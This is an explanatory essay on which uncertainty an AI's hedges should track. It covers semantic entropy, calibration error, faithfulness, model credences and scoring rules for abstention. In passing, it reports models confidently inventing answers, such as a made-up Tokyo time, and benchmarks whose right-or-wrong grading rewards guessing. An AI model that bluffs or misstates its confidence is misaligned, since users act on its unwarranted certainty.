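# Whose uncertainty should an AI's expressions of doubt track?

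## What a model's "I'm not sure" could be about

Large language models often include remarks about how far to trust what they write, such as "I think", "probably", "I'm 70% sure" or "I don't know". People use these remarks to decide whether an answer needs checking. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers on such "verbalized uncertainty" from 2022 onwards, most of which prompt a model for its confidence, usually as a number. There is less agreement on what that number should match. When a person says "I'm not sure", the doubt is their own, but the same words from a model could reflect the state of the model, the doubts of the people whose writing it learned from, or how hard the question is.

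In an invented example, someone asks a model what year a small town built its river bridge, and the model answers 1931. Its developers run the question 20 times, changing only the random seed. Twelve answers are 1931, five are 1928 and three are 1934. The developers find that the model's past answers with this much agreement were right 45% of the time. They ask ten local people who label data for them, and nine know the year. They also ask other models, and 20% get it right.

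| What the developers measured | Result | A sentence it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the model's own 20 answers | 0.6 | "I lean towards 1931, though I keep coming up with other years." |
| Past accuracy at that level of agreement | 45% | "My best guess is 1931, and it is a little more likely wrong than right." |
| Local annotators who know the year | 9 in 10 | "They built it in 1931." |
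| Other models that get the year right | 20% | "Models usually get this one wrong, so check the date." |

All four figures can be correct together. The annotators' figure reflects their certainty about the true year, which may not be 1931, so a model that copied their confident tone could give a wrong year without expressing any doubt.

### Stated and intrinsic confidence

Stated confidence is the degree of certainty that the model's words or numbers express. Words are much more open to interpretation than numbers. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A hedge (a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think") therefore has no fixed numerical value. Researchers who need a number estimate the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone, and call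 this its decisiveness. Grammar also matters, because "I am 60% certain" describes the speaker, while "It is 60% certain" describes the world. In one experiment, people found the impersonal form more trustworthy and the personal one more engaging. The dispute over the bridge is partly about which of these forms to use.

Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is by some measure other than its own statement. The 0.6 is one such measure, and the probability the model assigned to "1931" as it generated the answer is another. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of uncertainty as the dispersion of a model's predictions and point out that it has no ground truth. Someone could check the bridge's date in the town archive, but would find no record there of how widely the model's answers should have varied.

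Counting identical answers goes wrong when a model phrases one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get round this by sampling several answers, grouping those that share a meaning, and measuring the spread over the groups. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, which a language model judges. Writing $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls in group $c$, semantic entropy is

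$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x).$$

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group replaces them. In the bridge example, the shares are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, which give an entropy of about 0.94 with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all twenty answers were the same and about 3 if they all gave different years. If the eight answers outside the largest group had each given a different year, the top share would still be 0.6 but the entropy would be about 1.5, so even among measures of intrinsic confidence, one can change while another stays the same.

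The grouping takes judgement. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and registered doubt that hardly mattered. It still works fairly well. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it had a 79% chance of rating a random correct answer as more certain than a random incorrect one, compared with 69% for entropy computed without grouping by meaning. But it misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a much-copied web page had the bridge's date wrong, all 20 answers might give the same wrong date, and the entropy would be zero.

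### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. If a calibrated model attaches 0.45 to each of a hundred answers, about 45 of them are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural classifiers. The method sorts $n$ answers by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between accuracy and average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

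$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose the bridge model has already answered 100 questions, and the developers use three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.11. The bridge falls in the middle bin, where the gap is widest.

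A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model got 54 of the 100 right, so attaching 54% to every answer would have brought its ECE to zero. Liang and colleagues make the same point about constant scores in general.

The formula accepts either stated or intrinsic confidence, which can differ in the bridge example. "I'm 60% sure" would be faithful, meaning that the stated confidence matches the intrinsic confidence, but it would overstate the model's record. "I'm 45% sure" would be calibrated but unfaithful. Research has mostly focused on the record. Of the 159 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 test an uncertainty score against correctness and 6 test faithfulness.

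### Other people, other models

An annotator is a person who writes, labels or ranks the examples a model learns from, and annotator disagreement is the spread of labels that different annotators give the same item. If nine of the locals give one year and the tenth gives another, the entropy of their answers is about 0.33, well below the model's 0.94. Population difficulty is the share of a reference group, of people or of models, that gets a question wrong. For the bridge question, it is 0.1 among the locals and 0.8 among the other models. It would probably be close to 1 among annotators on another continent, so the figure means little without a named group. A question can be difficult even when annotators agree, as when ten annotators copy the same wrong date from a tourist leaflet.

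### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

The model's scattered answers might come from ambiguity in the question rather than ignorance. Suppose the town began the bridge in 1928 and opened it in 1931. "What year did the town build it?" then has two defensible answers, and even a model with perfect information could divide its answers between them. Doubt is *epistemic* if it comes from missing knowledge, so that more data would reduce it, and *aleatoric* if it comes from randomness or ambiguity that the available information cannot resolve. Liang and colleagues note that the boundary between the two depends on the set-up. Asking what year the bridge opened to traffic would remove this ambiguity, and any remaining scatter would come from ignorance.

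In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of matched questions to separate these causes. Each set has a version with one right answer, a version with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and a version that is ambiguous because it lacks the context needed to tell what it refers to. A model that lacks the knowledge should look it up or abstain, which means declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know". If a question has several acceptable answers, the model only needs to give one, and if the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user what they mean.

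The three small open-weight models in the experiment did little of this. They got 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions right and declined none of them, and on the ambiguous questions they overwhelmingly picked one reading and answered with apparent confidence. Larger models may well do better, but scale is less likely to fix the problem with the uncertainty measures. On questions with several valid answers, methods that rely on agreement among samples could perform worse than methods based on word probabilities, because disagreement on those questions doesn't indicate error. A bare "60%" for the bridge has the same defect, because the user can't tell from it whether to look up the date or rephrase the question.

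### Where the doubt comes from

Models acquire their habits of hedging during training, which has three broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a confident miss is penalized more than a tentative one. This penalty pushes the model's probabilities towards calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If the model puts too much or too little total probability on the group of texts it rates above some threshold, scaling the group's probabilities down or up would lower the penalty, so training can still easily improve the model. The argument covers only a single threshold, which is weaker than a low ECE, but it fits the results for OpenAI's GPT-4,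 whose confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

A calibrated model can still often be wrong. The bridge's date may occur just once in the training text, in an old county newspaper. For arbitrary facts like this, which can't be inferred from a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove in an idealised setting that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining also doesn't tie the model's probabilities to the words "I'm not sure". A hedge in the training text expresses its writer's uncertainty. When a local historian writes "built, we believe, around 1931", the model learns to predict "we believe", regardless of how much its own answers about the bridge vary.

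Developers next train the model to reproduce answers that people have written to sample requests, which is called behaviour cloning. The score now measures how well the model predicts the annotator's words, not whether it would have got the answer right unaided. If one of the nine knowledgeable locals writes the bridge example, the model practises saying "1931" without hedging, even though its own answers still vary. If the tenth writes it, the model practises saying "I don't know", perhaps on a question it could have answered. Imitation can therefore teach bluffing in the first case and false modesty in the second. The written answers may encourage bluffing more often. In three of four instruction datasets, Ulmer and colleagues found more phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken it, though many of the phrases they counted could do either.

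In the last stage, the model generates its own answers and is trained towards those that score higher. Because the answers are the model's own, the scores can carry information about what it gets right, but how much depends on the scorer. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then train the language model. The people and the reward model judge only the text of an answer, without access to the spread of the 20 samples behind it. They also tend to rate hedged answers lower. Ulmer and colleagues describe work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave weakened statements negative scores, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the bias to annotators, who often prefer confident and fluent answers. However, another study in the same review found that preference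 training worsened the calibration of models' word probabilities but improved that of the percentages they state.

When an automatic reward checks a model's answer against a key or a test, the scoring rule determines what the model learns about doubt. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, and developers choose between models partly by such scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher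 than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. When $t$ is 0.5, the penalty is 1 point. If the model's own 0.6 is the right figure to use, an answer about the bridge has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and the model should give it. If the 45% record is the right figure, the expected score is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, and the model should abstain. Over many questions like this one, the average reward for answering would match the figure calculated from the record.

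There are three positions on what a model's expressions of doubt should track. The first is that the model should report its own state, so if 12 of its 20 answers match, it should say something like "I lean towards 1931". The second is that its doubt should match how often such answers turn out to be right. If that is 45% of the time, the model should give that figure, however sure it is by its own measure. The third is that its doubt should depend on what people are unsure of and how they use words like "probably". On this view, a date that nine in ten locals know needs no hedge.

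## The view that doubt should report the model's own state

On this view, a model's hedges are honest only if they match the evidence the model itself has. The words "I'm not sure" report the speaker's own doubt. If a witness has no doubt about when a bridge was built but says "I'm not sure" because everyone else in the room is hesitating, the witness has said something false, even if the date is hard to establish. Readers are likely to understand the same words from a model in the same way.

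### Honesty and truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes a truthful system, whose statements agree with the facts, from an honest one, whose statements agree with its beliefs. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) treats both as part of honesty. It says a model should "give accurate information" and also be "honest about itself and its internal state" (quoted in Keeling and Street, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, 2024).

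An answer can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose the bridge dates from 1931. A model that flatly answers "1931" when only 12 of 20 samples gave that year is right about the bridge but misrepresents its own state. If the true year is 1928 and the model writes "I lean towards 1931", it describes its own state accurately even though its guess is wrong.

Calibration doesn't guarantee honesty in this second sense. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), point out that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. For example, a local historian might be right about 45% of bridge dates and admit it. A model could learn to write "I'd put it at 45%" whenever a question mentions a bridge, and it would be calibrated if it happened to be right equally often. But it would give the same figure for a bridge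 it dates the same way in all 20 samples as for one where it gives 20 different years. Askell and colleagues similarly say that imitating a humble and honest expert is not enough.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) turns the argument into a rule for single answers. If a model is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers, it should not state one decisively and omit the other. The rule applies faithfulness to each claim in an answer separately, regardless of whether the claim is accurate. For example, a model might state firmly that Barack Obama is an American politician and add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". This reply is faithful if the model, when sampled repeatedly, consistently calls him an American politician but gives varying birth years. Hedging a claim that the model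 makes consistently also breaks the rule. The models that Yona and colleagues tested mostly failed to follow it.

Users have a practical reason to want such reports. They can ask a local about the bridge or look up how often models get dates wrong, but unless they rerun the question many times, they can learn only from the model's wording that it nearly gave a different answer. Wording can also give more detail than a confidence score. For example, "I keep coming up with 1928 as well" gives the user a second year to look for in the town archive.

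People also act on what they read. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as a commitment whose strength should depend on what entitles the speaker to make it. If a model states 1931 flatly, a user may order a plaque and a school may plan a centenary for 2031, both relying on a certainty that the model never had. Bakhshi also distinguishes hedges that tie a claim to some evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from performed hesitancy, which sounds like doubt but has no identifiable basis. On the first position, performed hesitancy misreports the model's state as much as bluffing does.

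### Whose information "might" concerns

Many hedges, such as "The bridge might date from 1928," don't mention anyone's state of mind. On the main philosophical accounts, this sentence means roughly that some body of information doesn't rule out 1928, but the accounts differ over whose information that is.

On the simplest account, the doubt should track the speaker's uncertainty. Five of the model's 20 samples gave 1928, so the sentence is true whatever anyone else knows. A second account uses the knowledge of a group that includes the speaker. Keith DeRose, in *Epistemic Possibilities* (1991), also counts what the group has a relevant way of finding out. If the group includes the locals, and they know that the town built the bridge in 1931, the sentence is false, even though the model had no way to tell. On a third account, which John MacFarlane defends in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014),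 the relevant information is that of whoever is assessing the sentence. An archivist with the building records can then correctly call the sentence false, even though the model was entitled to write it.

The first position depends on the speaker's reading, or at least on a rule that lets speakers go by their own information. On the group account, a model could describe its own state perfectly and still say something false. To hedge well, it would have to estimate what the group knows, which brings it close to the third position, where doubt follows other people's doubt. MacFarlane's account causes less trouble, because what speakers may assert depends on how things look to them at the time. The model may write "might" in the same circumstances as on the speaker's reading, but when the archivist produces the records, it should withdraw its earlier claim as false.

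The speaker's reading faces a familiar difficulty. The archivist will naturally reply, "No, it can't have, they built it in 1931." If the model was only describing its own information, it's unclear what the archivist is disagreeing with. A defender can answer that the archivist is rejecting the date, not the model's report. A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because "I'm not sure" and "I lean towards 1931" concern the speaker on any of these accounts. A model that is meant to report its own state can use them instead of "might".

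DeRose's condition about finding out still matters for models that can search the web. If a single search would rule out 1928, "it might be 1928" sounds careless even when it accurately describes the model's present state. The first position requires the model to report its evidence accurately, and it needs a separate rule for when the model should look for more.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

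OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that it now follows five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This wording refers to the model's own uncertainty, which the first position says expressions of doubt should track.

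In the earlier, more explicit version, OpenAI (2025) asked the assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar", but that judgment covers the whole document and doesn't show that this sentence survived.

OpenAI's 2025 examples of permitted lying also fit the first position. In one, a developer instructs a model to play a bot called Fred and hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." In another, a user tries to get the model to confirm that certain chemicals make a dangerous weapon. OpenAI approves a reply that the model isn't aware of any such use, and labels it a lie of omission. "I'm not aware" can only be a lie here if it is meant to report what the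 model knows. Users of a model built to that version therefore could not assume that every "I'm not sure" was true.

On moral questions, the 2025 version instead tied doubt to whether the question had a valid opposing side. The model was supposed to say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and OpenAI marked "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a violation. A model whose own sampled answers were split would still not have been allowed to hedge.

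The corresponding document for Claude models is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). When announcing it, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty" as part of being a good and wise agent. An outside summary, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, lists these standards as being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of epistemic cowardice. If "calibrated" has its technical meaning, it refers to the model's record of right and wrong answers. "Non-deceptive" refers to the speaker's state, because deceiving people means leading them to believe something one doesn't believe. A model could meet both standards if its words matched its confidence and its confidence matched its record, but the list alone doesn't establish which standard takes priority when they conflict.

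### Whether a model has any confidence to report

The honesty argument assumes that there is something inside the model for its words to match. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute credences to language models, they generally mean literally that the models have the same kind of mental state that people have, one that helps to explain behaviour. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have such states.

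A model's own reports are weak evidence that it has degrees of confidence, because training on human writing would lead it to produce "I'm fairly sure" either way. Keeling and Street find it more promising to argue from what models can do. A model can steer through a simulated space with text commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

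There is also evidence from models' internal activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate network that takes these activations as input, to predict whether a sentence the model is processing is true. Such probes do better than chance, so the activations contain some information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this information need not amount to belief. If a model somehow desired things to be the case, and its desires were stronger for true propositions, a probe could predict truth from the strength of those desires. Even a belief-like representation might be all or nothing, with no degrees of confidence for the model to report. They were writing in July 2024, and the evidence may have changed since.

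DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that models have beliefs. On that view, "I'm not sure" can't misreport a belief. DeVilling compares models' confident inventions to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In one exchange DeVilling records, a user asks for the time in Tokyo and a model answers 3:47 PM. The model doesn't mention that it has no access to the current time until the user objects.

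A defender of the first position can give up the word "belief" and keep most of the position. A fuel gauge has no beliefs, but it can still show the wrong level. Similarly, 12 matching answers out of 20 is a fact about the model, which the model's wording can describe accurately or inaccurately. But it's hard to call a fuel gauge dishonest, so the argument for faithful hedges would then be that they help users, and other targets might help users more. Keeling and Street also doubt that this is what researchers want, since many say they want honest systems and not merely useful probabilities.

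DeVilling also avoids appealing to beliefs, by judging a model on whether the force of its assertions matches its evidence. This is similar to the first position but can give different results. Suppose a model with no tracking data is asked when a package will arrive and answers that it should take 3 to 5 business days. It would probably give much the same answer in all 20 samples, so it is confident by the measure used for the bridge, even though it has no information about this package. "What the speaker has to go on" could mean either the model's tendency to give one answer or its grounds for giving it. The honesty argument is most persuasive when the phrase means grounds, but re-sampling measures the tendency. This mismatch seems a more serious problem for the position than whether the word "belief" applies.

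### One confidence or several

Even if a model has confidence in its answers, there may be no single figure for it to report. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each candidate token $k$ the model computes a score $x_k$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer can set. A low temperature increases the differences between the candidates' probabilities, and a high one reduces them. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest set of leading candidates whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. Suppose the bridge model picks the year in one step, and its probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

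| Settings | 1931 | 1928 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Temperature 1, top-p threshold 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |

The model's weights are the same in every row. If the model acquired its confidence in training, as Keeling and Street suppose, that confidence shouldn't rise from 0.47 to 0.81 because someone changed a setting.

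Asking the model directly raises a similar problem. Suppose the developers ask, "Did the town build the bridge in 1931?" and the probabilities for the first word of the reply are 0.40 for "Yes", 0.10 for other ways of agreeing such as "sure", 0.20 for all the ways of saying no, 0.20 for "probably", and 0.10 for irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such figures into a credence. Taking "Yes" alone gives 0.40, adding the other ways of agreeing gives 0.50, and dividing that 0.50 by the total for yes and no together gives about 0.71. None of these rules accounts for "probably", which already expresses a degree of confidence, and there's no obvious way to combine its 20% probability with the 40% for "Yes". Rephrasing the question as "Is it true that the town built the bridge in 1931?" can also change all the figures.

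Keeling and Street give a partial answer to the problem of settings. Temperature 1 with no top-p restriction is a natural choice because it reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. But they think an explanation is still missing for why the spread of answers should reveal the model's credence, even at those settings.

The vagueness of ordinary hedges also supports the first position. People rarely have an exact figure for their own confidence either, and "I lean towards 1931, though I keep coming up with other years" fairly describes every row in the table, while "I'm 60% sure" fits only one. The objection is therefore stronger against numerical reports than verbal ones. It still applies to both when a decision depends on a cut-off. A model told to abstain below 0.5 would answer the bridge question at temperature 1 and decline it at temperature 2, although its knowledge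 had not changed.

### Faithful and wrong

The remaining objection is that even if a model has a state and can report it, the report may do little good when the state is wrong. If a model has learned a copied error and gives 1913 in all 20 samples, a faithful answer gives that year without a hedge, and the user has no warning.

The usual reply is that this is an error, not a lie, and that the two need different fixes. A developer can deal with the wrong date by improving the training data or having the model check a source. Those measures won't help if the model's wording doesn't match its state, because even good knowledge may not reach the user in usable form. In DeVilling's example, a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it words every answer as "The answer is X," so the user can't tell from the wording which 15 are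 wrong.

DeVilling would have the model state an answer directly when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and put its doubt first below 60%. This would help, but only because the confidence in the example is accurate. If the model were right on only 45% of the answers it held with 70% confidence, the same scheme would produce a mild qualifier where the user needed a strong warning. A hedge that faithfully reports the model's confidence is only as accurate as that confidence. If hedges are to come from the model's confidence, faithfulness is necessary for them to be useful, but it isn't sufficient.

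Defenders can narrow the gap by counting what the model knows about its own reliability as part of its information. A person who often misremembers dates can say, "I feel sure it was 1931, but I'm bad with dates," and still be giving an honest first-person report. If the developers told the bridge model that its answers with this much agreement had been right 45% of the time, that figure would become part of its information, and an honest report would have to reflect it. The first and second positions would then largely agree on what the model should say. A model that has no information about its record can't make this adjustment unless training has taught it something about its own reliability.

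Even the record would help only a little with the copied error. Twenty matching answers would put the question in the top bin of the earlier calibration table, where 80% of the model's answers were right. A model that relied on its record would therefore give the user an 80% probability for 1913. That is better than no warning, but many users would still not check the date.

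## The view that doubt should match how often answers are right

On this view, someone who acts on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be correct, whatever state the model was in when it produced it. People already use weather forecasts this way. Someone who hears there is a 30% chance of rain can decide whether to take an umbrella without having an opinion on whether the forecasting program believes it will rain.

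Suppose the town council asks the model for the bridge's date for a plaque, and the model answers with "I'm 60% sure." Replacing a plaque with the wrong year would cost £500, and paying someone to settle the date in the archive would cost £250. If the council takes the chance of an error to be 40%, skipping the archive has an expected cost of £200, which is less than the cost of checking. But the model's answers with this much agreement are wrong 55% of the time, so the expected cost is £275 and checking is the better choice. The council would make the worse decision because it treated an accurate description of the model's samples as the chance that the answer was right.

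This view also doesn't require deciding which confidence figure is the true one when the figures change with the sampling temperature or the phrasing of the question. Any of them can serve as a starting point, provided that someone has checked how often answers with that figure are right.

### Training GPT-3 on its own record

In an early demonstration of this idea, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers. As far as they knew, they were the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its answers in ordinary language. They chose arithmetic questions partly because GPT-3's strengths differed from people's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than they did on problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so copying human hedges wouldn't have made it calibrated.

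Their test suite has 21 types of arithmetic task, divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. For each sub-task in the training set, they gave GPT-3 a sample of 100 questions and labeled every answer with the percentage GPT-3 got right. If GPT-3 got 44% of a sub-task right, it learned to write "44%" after every answer in that sub-task, including the wrong ones. The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction.

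Another version used five words instead of percentages, with each word covering a fifth of the scale. Meaningless labels such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest". This fits the view that doubt should match the record, since the match depends on how often answers with a given label are right, not on what the label ordinarily means.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the method. The method could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. The label is the model's accuracy on a type of question, which may be very different from its chance of being right on one question of that type.

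They then tested the model on two kinds of question it hadn't seen in training. The scores below are mean squared errors between the confidence and the result, as percentages, so lower is better.

| Source of the confidence | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage the trained model states | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer's own words | 37.4 | 10.4 |
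| Probability of "True" after the answer, with training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| The same figure for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

The stated percentages did best on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. They were still too low, because these questions were easier for GPT-3 than its training questions (median accuracy was 65%, against 21% in training). On multiplication and division, the stated percentages did no better than using the same percentage for every question.

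Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned surface signs of difficulty. They fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, this model had an error of 17.7, against 12.7 for the trained GPT-3 (whose scores here differ from those in the main comparison). On questions with several right answers, the errors were almost equal, at 29.7 and 29.0, although GPT-3 was better calibrated. These results are evidence that GPT-3 used more than these surface signs, but the evidence is weaker on questions with several right answers.

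### Why squared error rewards the right probability

Lin and colleagues trained on labels because this was easier to implement, but they considered it more principled to use reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the actual probability gives the best expected score, as it does with squared error.

Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $q$ be the reported confidence, and let the reward be $-(q-y)^2$. Write $I$ for the information the model uses to form its report, and $p = P(y=1 \mid I)$ for the chance of being right given that information. The reward is $-(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $-q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is

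$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is largest when $q=p$. If $p$ is 0.45 for the bridge, reporting 45% gives an expected squared error of 0.2475, and reporting 60% raises it to 0.27.

Some reasonable-looking rewards encourage a model to overstate its certainty. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and $y$, its expected value would be $p + q(1-2p)$. This is linear in $q$, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless $p$ is exactly one half. In the bridge example, a model would do best to claim that 1931 was certainly wrong.

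The result depends on the phrase "given the information the model uses". Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about the dates of bridges, and all the questions look equally hard. Half of the dates were well covered in its training data, and it gets 90% of those right. It is mostly guessing on the other half and gets 10% right. If the model can use only how hard a question looks, its best report is 50% confidence every time, with an average squared error of 0.25. If it can also distinguish recall from guessing, it should report 90% when recalling and 10% when guessing, which lowers the error to 0.09.

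Both reports are calibrated, and each is the best possible given the information behind it. The first correctly reflects difficulty, while the second reflects something about the model itself. A model that uses self-knowledge gets a higher reward, but the reward can't supply self-knowledge that the model lacks.

A small experiment suggests that this worry applies in practice. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. The estimates came from the model's own judgments of its answers, adjusted to fit its record. But the trained model chose which questions to answer no better than a policy based on other models' accuracy, and Moon calls what it learned a "difficulty prior". The result may not generalize. Training Qwen2.5-7B on its own record worked better than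 training it on another model's, although Moon tried this only once.

The derivation also shows that intrinsic confidence still serves as evidence on this view. The 45% for the bridge came from looking up how often answers were right when about 12 of 20 samples agreed. If agreement were unrelated to accuracy, the best report would not depend on it.

### When to say "I don't know"

The same reasoning lies behind the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues want each question to state along with its threshold $t$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

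$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, a slip that would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
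| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of 3, the model should decline the bridge question whether its chance of being right is 60% or 45%.

In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues show that awarding $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentives. They find this easier to explain. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a guess must be more than 75% likely to be right to be worthwhile. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the scores again, so that a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and the expected score for answering is $p-t$.

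This last form shows how the abstention rule is related to squared error. Suppose a model with confidence $q$ answers whenever the threshold is below $q$. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = qy-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}y^2-\tfrac{1}{2}(q-y)^2.$$

The report doesn't affect $y^2/2$, so maximizing this average is the same as minimizing the squared error. Moon notes Schervish's more general 1989 result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like this one.

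Users therefore have a reason to prefer a percentage to a bare "I don't know", since people with different stakes can apply their own thresholds to it. The council's costs imply a threshold of 50%, and a pub quiz team might accept 10%. When a model abstains, it applies a threshold that someone else chose. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and that users rarely say how sure they need the model to be.

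Models don't reliably follow a confidence threshold even when the question states one. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with the scoring written into each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted when it would abstain. But when given explicit thresholds, the model abstained too often when its confidence was very low and answered too often when its confidence was above 50%.

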